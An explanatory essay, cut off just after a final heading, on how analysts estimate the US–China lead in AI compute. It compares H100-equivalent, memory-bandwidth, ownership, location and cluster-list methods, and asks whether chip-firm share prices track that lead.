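# Measuring a national lead in AI compute, and what the market value of AI chip firms says about it

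## What is a compute lead, and why is it compared with share prices?

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI systems. A country has a compute lead when it has more compute than a rival, and almost every published estimate of such a lead compares the United States with China. People care about the comparison because better AI seems to depend heavily on compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Ostrovsky (2026) that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress" (*6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

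No government or company publishes a full count of AI chips. Analysts estimate the total from earnings reports, customs records and press reports, and Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Ostrovsky that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have". The share prices of chip companies are public and change by the second. Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the world's AI chips, is worth trillions of dollars, so its share price can seem like an easier way to measure the lead than counting chips.

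### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. To use one, a computer multiplies the numbers in the input by the numbers in the model and adds up the results, many billions of times. Each multiplication or addition is one operation. An ordinary processor (a CPU) mostly handles tasks one after another, while a graphics processor (a GPU) performs many calculations at once. That is why GPUs, which Nvidia first sold for video games, turned out to suit AI, as Singh recounts in *From gaming chips to AI dominance*. *AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines an AI chip as one that is fast and efficient at the calculations AI needs but slow and inefficient at others. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips all fit this definition.

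Engineers rate these chips in operations per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about two quadrillion operations per second, or two petaflops, on 8-bit numbers, which are eight binary digits long. On 16-bit numbers its speed is about half that, because peak speed usually falls in proportion as the numbers get longer, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI. Analysts often express other chips as multiples of the H100, in H100-equivalents (H100e). All these ratings are theoretical peak speeds, and chips run slower in real work.

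Chips are used for both training and inference. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's numbers slightly each time, until its outputs are good. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question or translate a sentence.

Training comes in bursts, while inference runs day and night for as long as people use the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed that the training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or a little over eight weeks on 2,000 chips. After such a run, the cluster sits idle or moves on to other work. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that inference in China keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock, while training needs a pool of about 128,000 H100e that is active for some four months a year. Both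 estimates involve a good deal of guesswork, as acknowledged in the article, and I would not rely on either. The distinction still affects what a lead means because training needs the best chips, so a country could have plenty of compute to serve its users but too little to build its next model.

### Who designs, makes, owns and uses a chip

Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the silicon for the leading American designs and joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies the processor with data. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

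The finished chips then go mostly to a handful of very large cloud and data-centre companies, known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon. Google is an exception, since it designs and owns its TPUs, rents some out and trains its own models on them.

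Press coverage tends to blur the difference between designing chips and controlling their use. NDTV's *In Numbers, How Nvidia Became The King Of AI Compute Capacity*, published in November 2026, reports that Nvidia "controlled" 63% of global AI compute capacity. Nvidia designed the chips behind that figure but sold most of them, and the buyers decide what runs on them.

### Located, owned and accessible compute

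One batch of chips can involve four countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through a data centre in Indonesia. An American firm designed the chips, a Taiwanese firm made them, a data centre in Indonesia houses them, and a Chinese company trains models on them. Whether they count towards China's total depends on which of three definitions the analyst uses.

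**Located compute** means the chips inside a country's borders. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Location matters to governments because it gives them jurisdiction. A country with no AI data centres on its soil has fewer choices about how to legislate for them, according to a TIME article on research that mapped the world's cloud GPUs.

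**Owned compute** is the chips that belong to a country's firms, wherever the chips are located. By this definition, Epoch AI put China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The two Chinese shares come from different records and dates and use different definitions, so we can't conclude much from the gap between them.

**Accessible compute** is everything a country's firms can use, including chips they rent abroad. The INF Tech chips are a small example. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also notes that many big computing clusters are available remotely, so their location does not determine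 who uses them.

Accessible compute is probably the definition closest to what an AI developer cares about, but it is the hardest to count because rental contracts are private. A foreign government can also cut off this access more easily than it can take away chips already in a Chinese data centre.

### The export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to AI compute in steps. In October 2022 it limited sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In October 2023 it widened the limits to cover the slower versions that Nvidia had produced for Chinese buyers. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was still selling there.

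Policy has since both loosened and tightened. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department authorised sales to Chinese companies of more than 879,000 chips of the stronger H200 class. However, Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China and that it is unclear how many of the authorised chips arrived.

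Most Chinese firms could legally rent advanced chips abroad until November 2026. A new rule now requires a licence to ship such chips to any data centre in the world that will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores about 16,000 (2,000 times 8), so the threshold is about 750 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be well over it.

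### Stock and flow

A compute lead can be measured by stock, which is all the chips in use at a given date, or by flow, which is the chips added over a period such as a year. Two analysts who agree on the chip counts can still disagree about the lead if one uses the stock and the other uses the flow.

Suppose country A has 100,000 chips and adds 50,000 a year, while country B has 20,000 and adds 20,000 a year.

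| | A's stock | B's stock | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5.0 to 1 | 80,000 |
| After one year | 150,000 | 40,000 | 3.8 to 1 | 110,000 |
| After two years | 200,000 | 60,000 | 3.3 to 1 | 140,000 |

Measured as a ratio, A's lead shrinks every year towards the ratio of yearly additions, 2.5 to 1, but measured in chips it grows by 30,000 a year. Both descriptions are correct, so a politician or a chip company can choose whichever suits their argument.

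In practice the flow is growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold, and the latest two years' about 84%. So the stock is mostly recent purchases, and a country that stops buying falls behind fast. One that held 10% of the world's compute and added nothing for a year while the total grew 2.5 times would end the year with 4%. A change in export rules can therefore shift the balance of stocks within a year or two, even if no country loses the chips it already has.

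Published figures for the stock of AI chips are also approximate. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready for installation, including some not yet running in a data centre, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. It thinks retirements matter little because older chips are such a small part of the total.

### The argument from share prices

A company's market capitalisation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. This is the market value of the company's equity, and it depends mainly on the profits investors expect the company to earn. Nvidia's shares closed at $165.05 on 23 November 2026, which gave it a market capitalisation of about $4 trillion, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia makes Wall Street history as Jensen Huang’s returns*. That works out at about 24 billion shares.

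Commentators often put the market value of AI firms next to figures for national compute. *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025) is a clear example, a pair of short essays that answer the question in opposite ways. Sean Kenji Starrs, a lecturer in international development at King's College London, argues that China will not win. He begins with "how far ahead the US is", and his first evidence is market value. In early November 2025 the ten most valuable listed AI firms were all American, as were 37 of the top 50, and Nvidia had just become the first company worth $5 trillion. China had four firms in the top 50, the same number as Israel. He then gives compute figures of 39.7 million petaflops for the United States and 400,000 for China.

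Starrs treats the two as separate signs of the same American lead and does not claim that the first proves the second. Others just report them together. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, puts the US share of frontier AI compute at about 75% and also calls Nvidia the world's most valuable company. NDTV reports Nvidia's market value alongside its share of global compute.

Readers could easily infer from a chip firm's value that its home country is far ahead in compute, but this inference depends on three claims that could be true today and stop being true later. The first is that investors value a firm at trillions because they expect it to sell a great many chips at a high profit. The second is that it can do so only if its chips are better than its rivals' chips. The third is that most of those chips go to the firm's home country, or at least to companies from there. If all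 three hold, that country should have much more compute than a rival whose chip firms are worth far less. The third claim looks especially vulnerable, since Nvidia earns its profit whether the buyer builds in Texas or in Malaysia.

There are reasons to be wary of both the compute figures and the share prices. Starrs's compute figures put the United States ahead by about 100 to 1, and China behind India. Epoch AI's shares of compute by location put the American lead at about 7 to 1. The two sources cover different dates, but that cannot plausibly explain such a large disagreement.

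Share prices pose a problem too, because they can move sharply when the compute lead barely changes. On that same Monday in November 2026, Nvidia's shares rose 31% after the company reinstated Jensen Huang, its co-founder, as chief executive, less than two weeks after he had left. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, points out that the rise was worth about $1 trillion, or roughly a quarter of the company's value at the end of the day. The chips in American and Chinese data centres had barely changed since Friday. A price can still follow the lead over several years, so one day's jump does not refute the argument. But it does leave two questions, whether anyone can measure the compute lead and whether a chip firm's share price measures it.

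## How do analysts put different chips on one scale?

Measuring the lead requires adding up chips that differ greatly in speed. China's stock includes several generations of Nvidia chips, slower models that Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers, and several versions of Huawei's Ascend. Most analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) and add up the results. The total depends heavily on which chip specification they use for the conversion.

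### From peak speed to H100-equivalents

The calculation goes like this:

1. Take the chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the US export rules, which is its peak speed times the bits per operation.
2. Divide by the TPP of an H100.
3. Multiply by the number of chips.

The H100's peak speed is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Its 16-bit speed of 989 trillion gives almost the same TPP, so analysts can compare chips whose makers quote speeds for numbers of different lengths.

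Take the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, lists its peak speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. That is 15% of the H100's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 1,495,352 H20s, and 15% of that is about 224,000 H100e. (The seven digits come out of a model of Nvidia's sales, so they suggest far more precision than the estimate has.)

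Epoch AI divides a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, without multiplying by the number of bits. For most chips the ratio is the same either way. Nvidia's B300, the strongest chip of its Blackwell generation, is an exception. Its 4-bit speed is 13.5 quadrillion operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed instead of the usual two. So a B300 counts as 2.3 H100e at 8 bits and 3.4 H100e at 4 bits.

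Which figure is better depends on whether developers actually calculate with 4-bit numbers. Most AI training probably did not do so yet at the end of 2025, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The paper estimated how much compute each country would get from chips made in 2026 if China could neither import nor smuggle any, and put the United States 21 times ahead at 8 bits and 49 times ahead at 4 bits. It argued against selling China the H200, an older Nvidia chip, and the 8-bit figures help that argument because they make the H200 look closer to the B300. Even so, its reason for preferring them seems sound for the end of 2025.

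Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the figure that Epoch AI uses. The higher number applies only to work in which the chip can skip some of the operations. Comparing it with the ordinary speed of a Huawei chip therefore overstates Nvidia's relative speed by a factor of two.

### Counting the same chips by memory bandwidth

A chip's memory bandwidth is the maximum rate at which its memory can supply the numbers it calculates with. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must reread the model's numbers and their record of the conversation. This takes little arithmetic per byte, so a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Training and reading the user's prompt take more arithmetic per byte, so peak speed matters more for them.

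Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to comply with the export rules but gave it more bandwidth than the H100, 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. Measured by bandwidth, each H20 counts as 1.2 H100s, so the same 1.5 million chips come to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, eight times the first total.

This is why published descriptions of the H20 seem to contradict each other. Tom's Hardware calls it up to 6.69 times slower than the H100, which is the ratio of their 8-bit speeds. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated shortly before mass production that the H20 would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, which is close to the ratio of their bandwidths.

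Recounting only the H20s by memory bandwidth would be unfair, since American chips have memory bandwidth too. The table converts six chips both ways. It uses 8-bit speeds for all but Huawei's Ascend 910C, which does not natively support 8-bit floating-point numbers, so it is compared at 16-bit speed.

| Chip | H100s by arithmetic | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 |
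| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Counting by bandwidth hardly changes the figure for the B300, which American companies buy in huge numbers, but it raises the figures for the H20 and the Ascend 950DT a lot, so China looks stronger. ChinaTalk, which uses H100e throughout, acknowledges that the unit suits training better than inference. For the H20s, 224,000 is probably the more useful figure for judging who can train the next leading model, and 1.8 million for judging how many users China can serve.

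### Huawei's 950DT against Nvidia's B300

The same problem comes up when analysts compare each country's best chips. Epoch AI compares the B300 with the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei has planned for the last quarter of 2026.

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT | B300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 13.5 quadrillion | 2 quadrillion | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 times |
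| Price | about $40,000 | about $20,000 (assumed) | |
| 4-bit operations per second per dollar | 0.34 trillion | 0.10 trillion | about 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | none |

A writer could quote the top row to show that Huawei is far behind, or the bottom row to show that it has caught up. The rows that involve dollars are the least certain, because Epoch AI assumed Huawei's price. If the 950DT cost $30,000, the B300 would deliver about five times as much arithmetic per dollar and 1.5 times as much bandwidth per dollar. The choice of 4-bit numbers favours Nvidia. At 8 bits, the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950DT but does only a little over twice as much arithmetic per dollar.

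Huawei sells another version of the same chip, the 950PR, with identical processors but cheaper memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second. It intends the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for writing answers. Both count as about half an H100e, although the 950DT has two and a half times the memory bandwidth.

### What an H100e figure leaves out

The calculation leaves out memory capacity. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and its H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e because their arithmetic speed is the same. Capacity matters because when a large model does not fit on one chip, the developer must split it across several, which then have to exchange data constantly. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips and reported that memory became its main bottleneck.

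An H100e total also doesn't depend on how the chips are connected, or whether they are connected at all. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks into one fast network, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in a single rack. On paper, a CloudMatrix adds up to about 290 H100e and an NVL72 with Nvidia's B200 chips to about 165. Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips, and each can send 0.4 terabytes per second to the others, against 0.9 for Nvidia's. But Nvidia's speed per chip falls to about 0.1 terabytes per second once data leaves the rack, so a job too big for 72 chips might suit Huawei's larger group. Epoch AI considers these big systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, though it thinks there is too little evidence from real use to assume that they make up for weaker chips.

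**Software** may matter even more. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a collection of tools and libraries that Nvidia has been refining since 2007. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, is about twelve years younger. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers often complain about its crashes and poor documentation. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

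CANN could improve quickly, since the shortage of Nvidia chips pushes Chinese developers to use it and report its faults. Meituan's LongCat suggests that large training runs on Chinese chips are now possible, although nobody outside the company can verify its account. Software also makes a large difference on Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis ran the same Nvidia rack with two programs for serving models, at the same response speed for each user. Each GPU produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program and 9,228 with the other.

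### How fast Ascend chips run in practice

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in real work. If Ascend and Nvidia chips had similar utilisation, H100e would still give a fair comparison. Few published measurements exist for Ascend, and most come from companies with a stake in the result.

DeepSeek, which uses chips from both companies, tested the Ascend 910C and found that it reached about 60% of the H100's performance, although its theoretical peak is 76% of the H100's. Blablová and Rahman multiply this 60% by the H100's theoretical peak and conclude that the 910C achieved about 80% of its own peak. That estimate looks too high, because the H100 reached only 70–75% of its peak in SemiAnalysis tests that they also report. If DeepSeek compared the real speeds of the two chips, the 910C achieved between 56% and 60% of its peak.

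Large training runs get much lower utilisation, because thousands of chips have to wait for each other. Huawei reported about 30% when it trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). Huawei sells the chips and had tuned the run, so other users would probably get less. It also says it has raised utilisation by 1.5 times, but has not given the starting point. Meituan has not published its utilisation.

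The other ratio in circulation comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who reportedly said in a leaked talk with investors in July 2026 that 16,000 Huawei chips were equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. He was raising money and may have wanted DeepSeek's hardware to sound adequate. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but not for training. Using his own model, he estimates that a GB300 (a B300 in Nvidia's rack system) equals about three 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training, but he has not run the chips side by side. If his estimates are roughly right, the 8-bit H100e ratio of 4.5 overstates Nvidia's advantage in inference and understates it by about half in training.

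### Why not count chips or dollars?

Counting chips is simpler than adding up their computing power, but it treats an H20 and a B300 as equal even though the B300 can perform about 15 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, but expects those chips to have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Comparing the two companies by chip count alone would therefore overstate Huawei's relative output by a factor of six or more.

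Spending is a flawed measure of compute, even though companies report it, because a dollar buys very different amounts of compute depending on who spends it. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates what companies pay for several chips. The first three rows below use its prices, and the last two use prices from Epoch AI's comparison of the B300 and the 950DT.

| Chip | Price per chip | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
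|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 2.3 | $17,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | $20,000 (assumed) | 0.5 | $40,000 |

On these figures, a dollar that Google spends on its own TPUs buys nearly five times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on H100s. Much of the difference is profit, since Nvidia keeps about three quarters of the price of a GPU as gross margin. Amazon, which designs Trainium itself, pays much closer to the cost of production. If American companies switched from Nvidia's chips to their own, their spending could fall while their compute grew.

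Prices also change with supply. In March 2024 analysts estimated that an H100 cost between $25,000 and $40,000, and by September SemiAnalysis was quoting $20,000 to $23,000. Comparisons of value for money depend on which price is used. Blablová and Rahman find that the H100 and Huawei's older Ascend 910B offered equal arithmetic per dollar, based on the H100's original retail price of $44,000. At You and colleagues' average price of $25,000, the H100 offers about 1.7 times as much per dollar as the 910B.

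National comparisons have the same problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in data centres as Chinese cloud companies do. The article, which argues for keeping the export controls, also estimates that Huawei made at most 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, a gap of at least 20 to 1. Both ratios can be right, but neither can be calculated from the other, because Chinese companies also buy Nvidia chips and data-centre budgets pay for buildings and power as well as processors.

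### The case for H100e

The main argument for H100e is that analysts can calculate it for almost any chip from published specifications, which Epoch AI lists for more than 180 AI chips. They can also estimate a missing specification. You et al., for example, could not find a published 8-bit speed for the Ascend 910C, so they assumed that it was double the 16-bit speed. Measured performance would be a better basis if it were available for every chip, on the same work and with equally good software. But only a handful of results exist, often from the seller, and they seem to go out of date quickly, since performance on one Nvidia rack differed fivefold between two programs.

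An imperfect unit also matters little when the gap is very large. Epoch AI estimated what Huawei could make in 2026 using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's output was nearly 200 times larger by arithmetic and 71 times larger by memory bandwidth, so Nvidia is far ahead by either measure. The unit matters more for the H20s, which make up nearly half of the H100e that ChinaTalk thinks China has legally bought from foreign companies, because their count changes eightfold depending on the unit.

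## How much AI compute do the United States and China have on record?

Published estimates of the American lead over China in AI compute range from about 5 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Epoch AI produced all three estimates below and used peak speeds each time, but the estimates differ in what they count and in their dates.

| What counts | Date | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
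| Chips by the country where they ended up, including chips made in China | sales since 2022, published October 2026 and updated 12 November | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Chips by owner, without smuggled or rented ones | end of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% | 14 to 1 |

Dividing the US share by the Chinese share gives ratios of 5 (75 ÷ 15), 7.2 (72 ÷ 10) and 14.2 (71 ÷ 5). The Chinese government also has its own total, which covers only China. Each method misses something different, so the reliability of a ratio depends on how the analysts estimated the shares.

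### How many AI chips are there?

The ownership estimate starts from all the AI chips sold in the world. Nvidia, the biggest seller, reports its AI computing revenue every quarter but does not regularly publish how many chips of each type it sold. Epoch AI estimates those numbers from the revenue. It uses Nvidia's announcements to estimate the mix of chips sold each quarter, then divides the revenue by estimated prices.

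A wrong guess about the mix of chips sold distorts an estimate of total compute even when the revenue figure is exact. Suppose Nvidia earned $40 billion in a quarter, half from H100s at $25,000 each and half from B300s at $40,000 each. It would have sold 800,000 H100s and 500,000 B300s, or about 1.95 million H100e. If it had sold only B300s, the same revenue would mean 1 million chips, or 2.3 million H100e.

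Epoch AI checks its model against Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025. Other designers disclose less. Epoch AI is least confident about its estimate for Amazon's Trainium, which relies on the size of Amazon's data centres for a minimum and otherwise on indirect evidence. For most chips, Epoch AI's 90% interval spans a factor of about two, so an estimate of 1 million chips means that it thinks there is a 90% chance the true number is between roughly 700,000 and 1.5 million.

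The database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. It omits Chinese designers other than Huawei, so it slightly understates China's share.

By this method, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100e in early 2026. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 gives 17.1 million, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Another Epoch AI estimate is that roughly 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Some of the difference comes from the time it takes to install chips. If three months pass between sale and operation, as Epoch AI assumes, only about 16 million of those were running at the end of the year. Stanford reports the same growth rate as Epoch AI, 3.3 times a year, so its total probably draws on the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

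### How fast is the total growing?

The figure of 3.3 times a year, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, is an average since 2022. That period includes 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy H100s and the compute added each quarter grew at roughly six times a year. Growth has slowed since then. The peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, a doubling time of a little under nine months.

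Starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, growth of 3.3 times a year would give 66 million at the end of 2026, and growth of 2.6 times would give 52 million. The newer, slower rate seems the better guide, although Epoch AI warns that the latest quarters may reflect a lull between Nvidia's chip generations.

Press reports sometimes mix up chips and H100e. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world's data centres held about 20 million AI chips in mid-2026, and that the number should double roughly every nine months to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI gives the same doubling time for the computing power of newly sold chips. The number of chips should grow more slowly, because each generation is faster than the last. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more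 of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled. So 200 million chips is probably too high, even if compute grows as expected.

Epoch AI has also built an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, with a very long record of earlier steps in memory. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6 times in the same year (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of this capacity but only 50% of peak computing power. The index is theoretical, and when Epoch AI tested it with an actual model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

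It is hard to tell whether China's share would be higher or lower under the index. Chinese companies have legally bought few Blackwells, which would lower the share, but the H20s they bought have memory almost as fast as the H200's.

### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the total among companies by combining sellers' disclosures about their customers with analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Nobody outside Nvidia knows exactly what share of its chips went to Microsoft, for example, so Epoch AI runs a simulation that many times picks a total and a share at random from plausible ranges and multiplies them. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

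Chinese buyers are easier to identify than most because some chip models went almost entirely to China. These include Huawei's Ascends and the H800, H20 and MI308X, which Nvidia and AMD designed around the export controls. Identifying buyers by chip model misses an ordinary H100 that was sold to a buyer in Singapore and then moved to China.

Epoch AI cautions that two companies' intervals could overlap even if one company is clearly ahead, because some errors affect both estimates in the same direction. If Nvidia sold more chips than the model assumes, for example, Microsoft and Meta probably both own more than estimated. Such errors cancel out less in the comparison between countries. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, so an error in Nvidia's sales would mostly change the American total.

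The five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or about 1 million H100e, and their share has fallen. Google was the largest owner, with around 5 million H100e, five times as much as all Chinese companies combined. Almost 4 million of that was in its own TPUs (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e, about double what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

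The 14 to 1 ratio compares only five American companies with all of China's industry. About 24% of the world's compute belongs to neither group. Some of that is American too, including the chips of the cloud company CoreWeave and of xAI, which owned most of the compute it used. If half of the 24% were American, the ratio would be about 17 to 1.

Ownership figures also overstate how much American compute goes into developing leading models. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether that uses more compute than their AI labs do. Its best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind used a little under half of Google's total. Together, these four leading American labs would have had less than 6.5 million H100e, out of about 16 million in operation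 worldwide. Chinese internet companies presumably also split their chips between products and research, so comparing only labs might not narrow the American lead.

The dates are approximate as well. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not run in a data centre until months later. This delay probably affects the American total more, because American companies bought more chips in the most recent quarters.

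### Where are the chips?

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer estimates where AI chips end up, regardless of who owns them, and puts the United States' share at 72% and China's at about 10%. Most countries make no AI chips, so nearly all the chips in them must have been imported and should appear in customs records. The estimates also use data on domestic production, so China's share includes the chips made there.

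The American share by location, 72%, is almost the same as the hyperscalers' share by ownership, but only by coincidence. Hyperscalers have many data centres outside the United States, and the American share includes chips that belong to other companies.

China's share doubles when chips are counted by location instead of by owner. Smuggling could explain much of the difference, since smuggled chips are in China but are missing from the ownership count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025. Adding those to the 1 million that Chinese companies bought openly would bring China to about 8% of the world total. Some of the remaining difference may come from chips by smaller Chinese designers, chips that foreign companies keep in China, and the later period that the location figure covers.

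Customs records list categories of goods and their value in dollars, so analysts have to estimate how much computing power a shipment of servers contained. Two countries can also record the same trade differently. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst would therefore count $3.2 billion of servers in either China or Malaysia, depending on which country's records they used.

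### What do lists of known clusters show?

Another approach is to count the computers themselves. Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters gives the location, owner, and type and number of chips for each one, with a source for each claim. The compilers grade how certain they are that each cluster exists and mark possible duplicates. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the listed performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had some of the world's largest scientific supercomputers, had very little of it.

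The list's main weakness is its coverage, which Epoch AI estimates at only 10–20% of the world's total AI compute. The ratio of 5 to 1 would still be right if the list covered the same share of American and Chinese compute, but there is no reason to expect that. If it covered twice as large a share of American compute as of Chinese compute, the true ratio would be 2.5 to 1, and in the opposite case it would be 10 to 1.

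Chinese secrecy would suggest that the list misses more of China's compute than of America's. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used this list up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public. Yet both of the other methods give China a smaller share than the list does. This may be partly because the list is older and China's share has been falling. The list may also miss more of America's compute than of China's, since Google doesn't have to announce every data center where it uses TPUs.

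Epoch AI also tracks large data centres in a separate database, *AI data centers*, which has much better coverage. By September 2026, it included 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

Many rows in the cluster list describe planned clusters. The entry for Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, is based on a planned one-gigawatt data centre. The compilers assumed that it would use Nvidia's GB200 chips and estimated that it would hold 450,000 of them, or 1.1 million H100e. They describe some other entries as very rough guesses. One planned campus in Abu Dhabi is listed at 20 million H100e, as much compute as all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

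Plans like these may explain the strange figures Sean Kenji Starrs quoted in November 2025, which put the United States 100 times ahead of China, and China behind India. His 39.7 million petaflops for the United States would equal about 20 million H100s at 8 bits or 40 million at 16 bits. Even the lower number matches worldwide sales through the end of 2025, so the American figure must include chips that had not yet been installed. Counting planned chips would also explain India's position, since the Reliance project alone would exceed the 400,000 petaflops he gave for China.

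The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information about Chinese projects. The 100 to 1 figure therefore seems to compare American plans with the existing Chinese compute that outsiders know about, so it is not a reliable estimate of the lead.

### Which ratio should people use?

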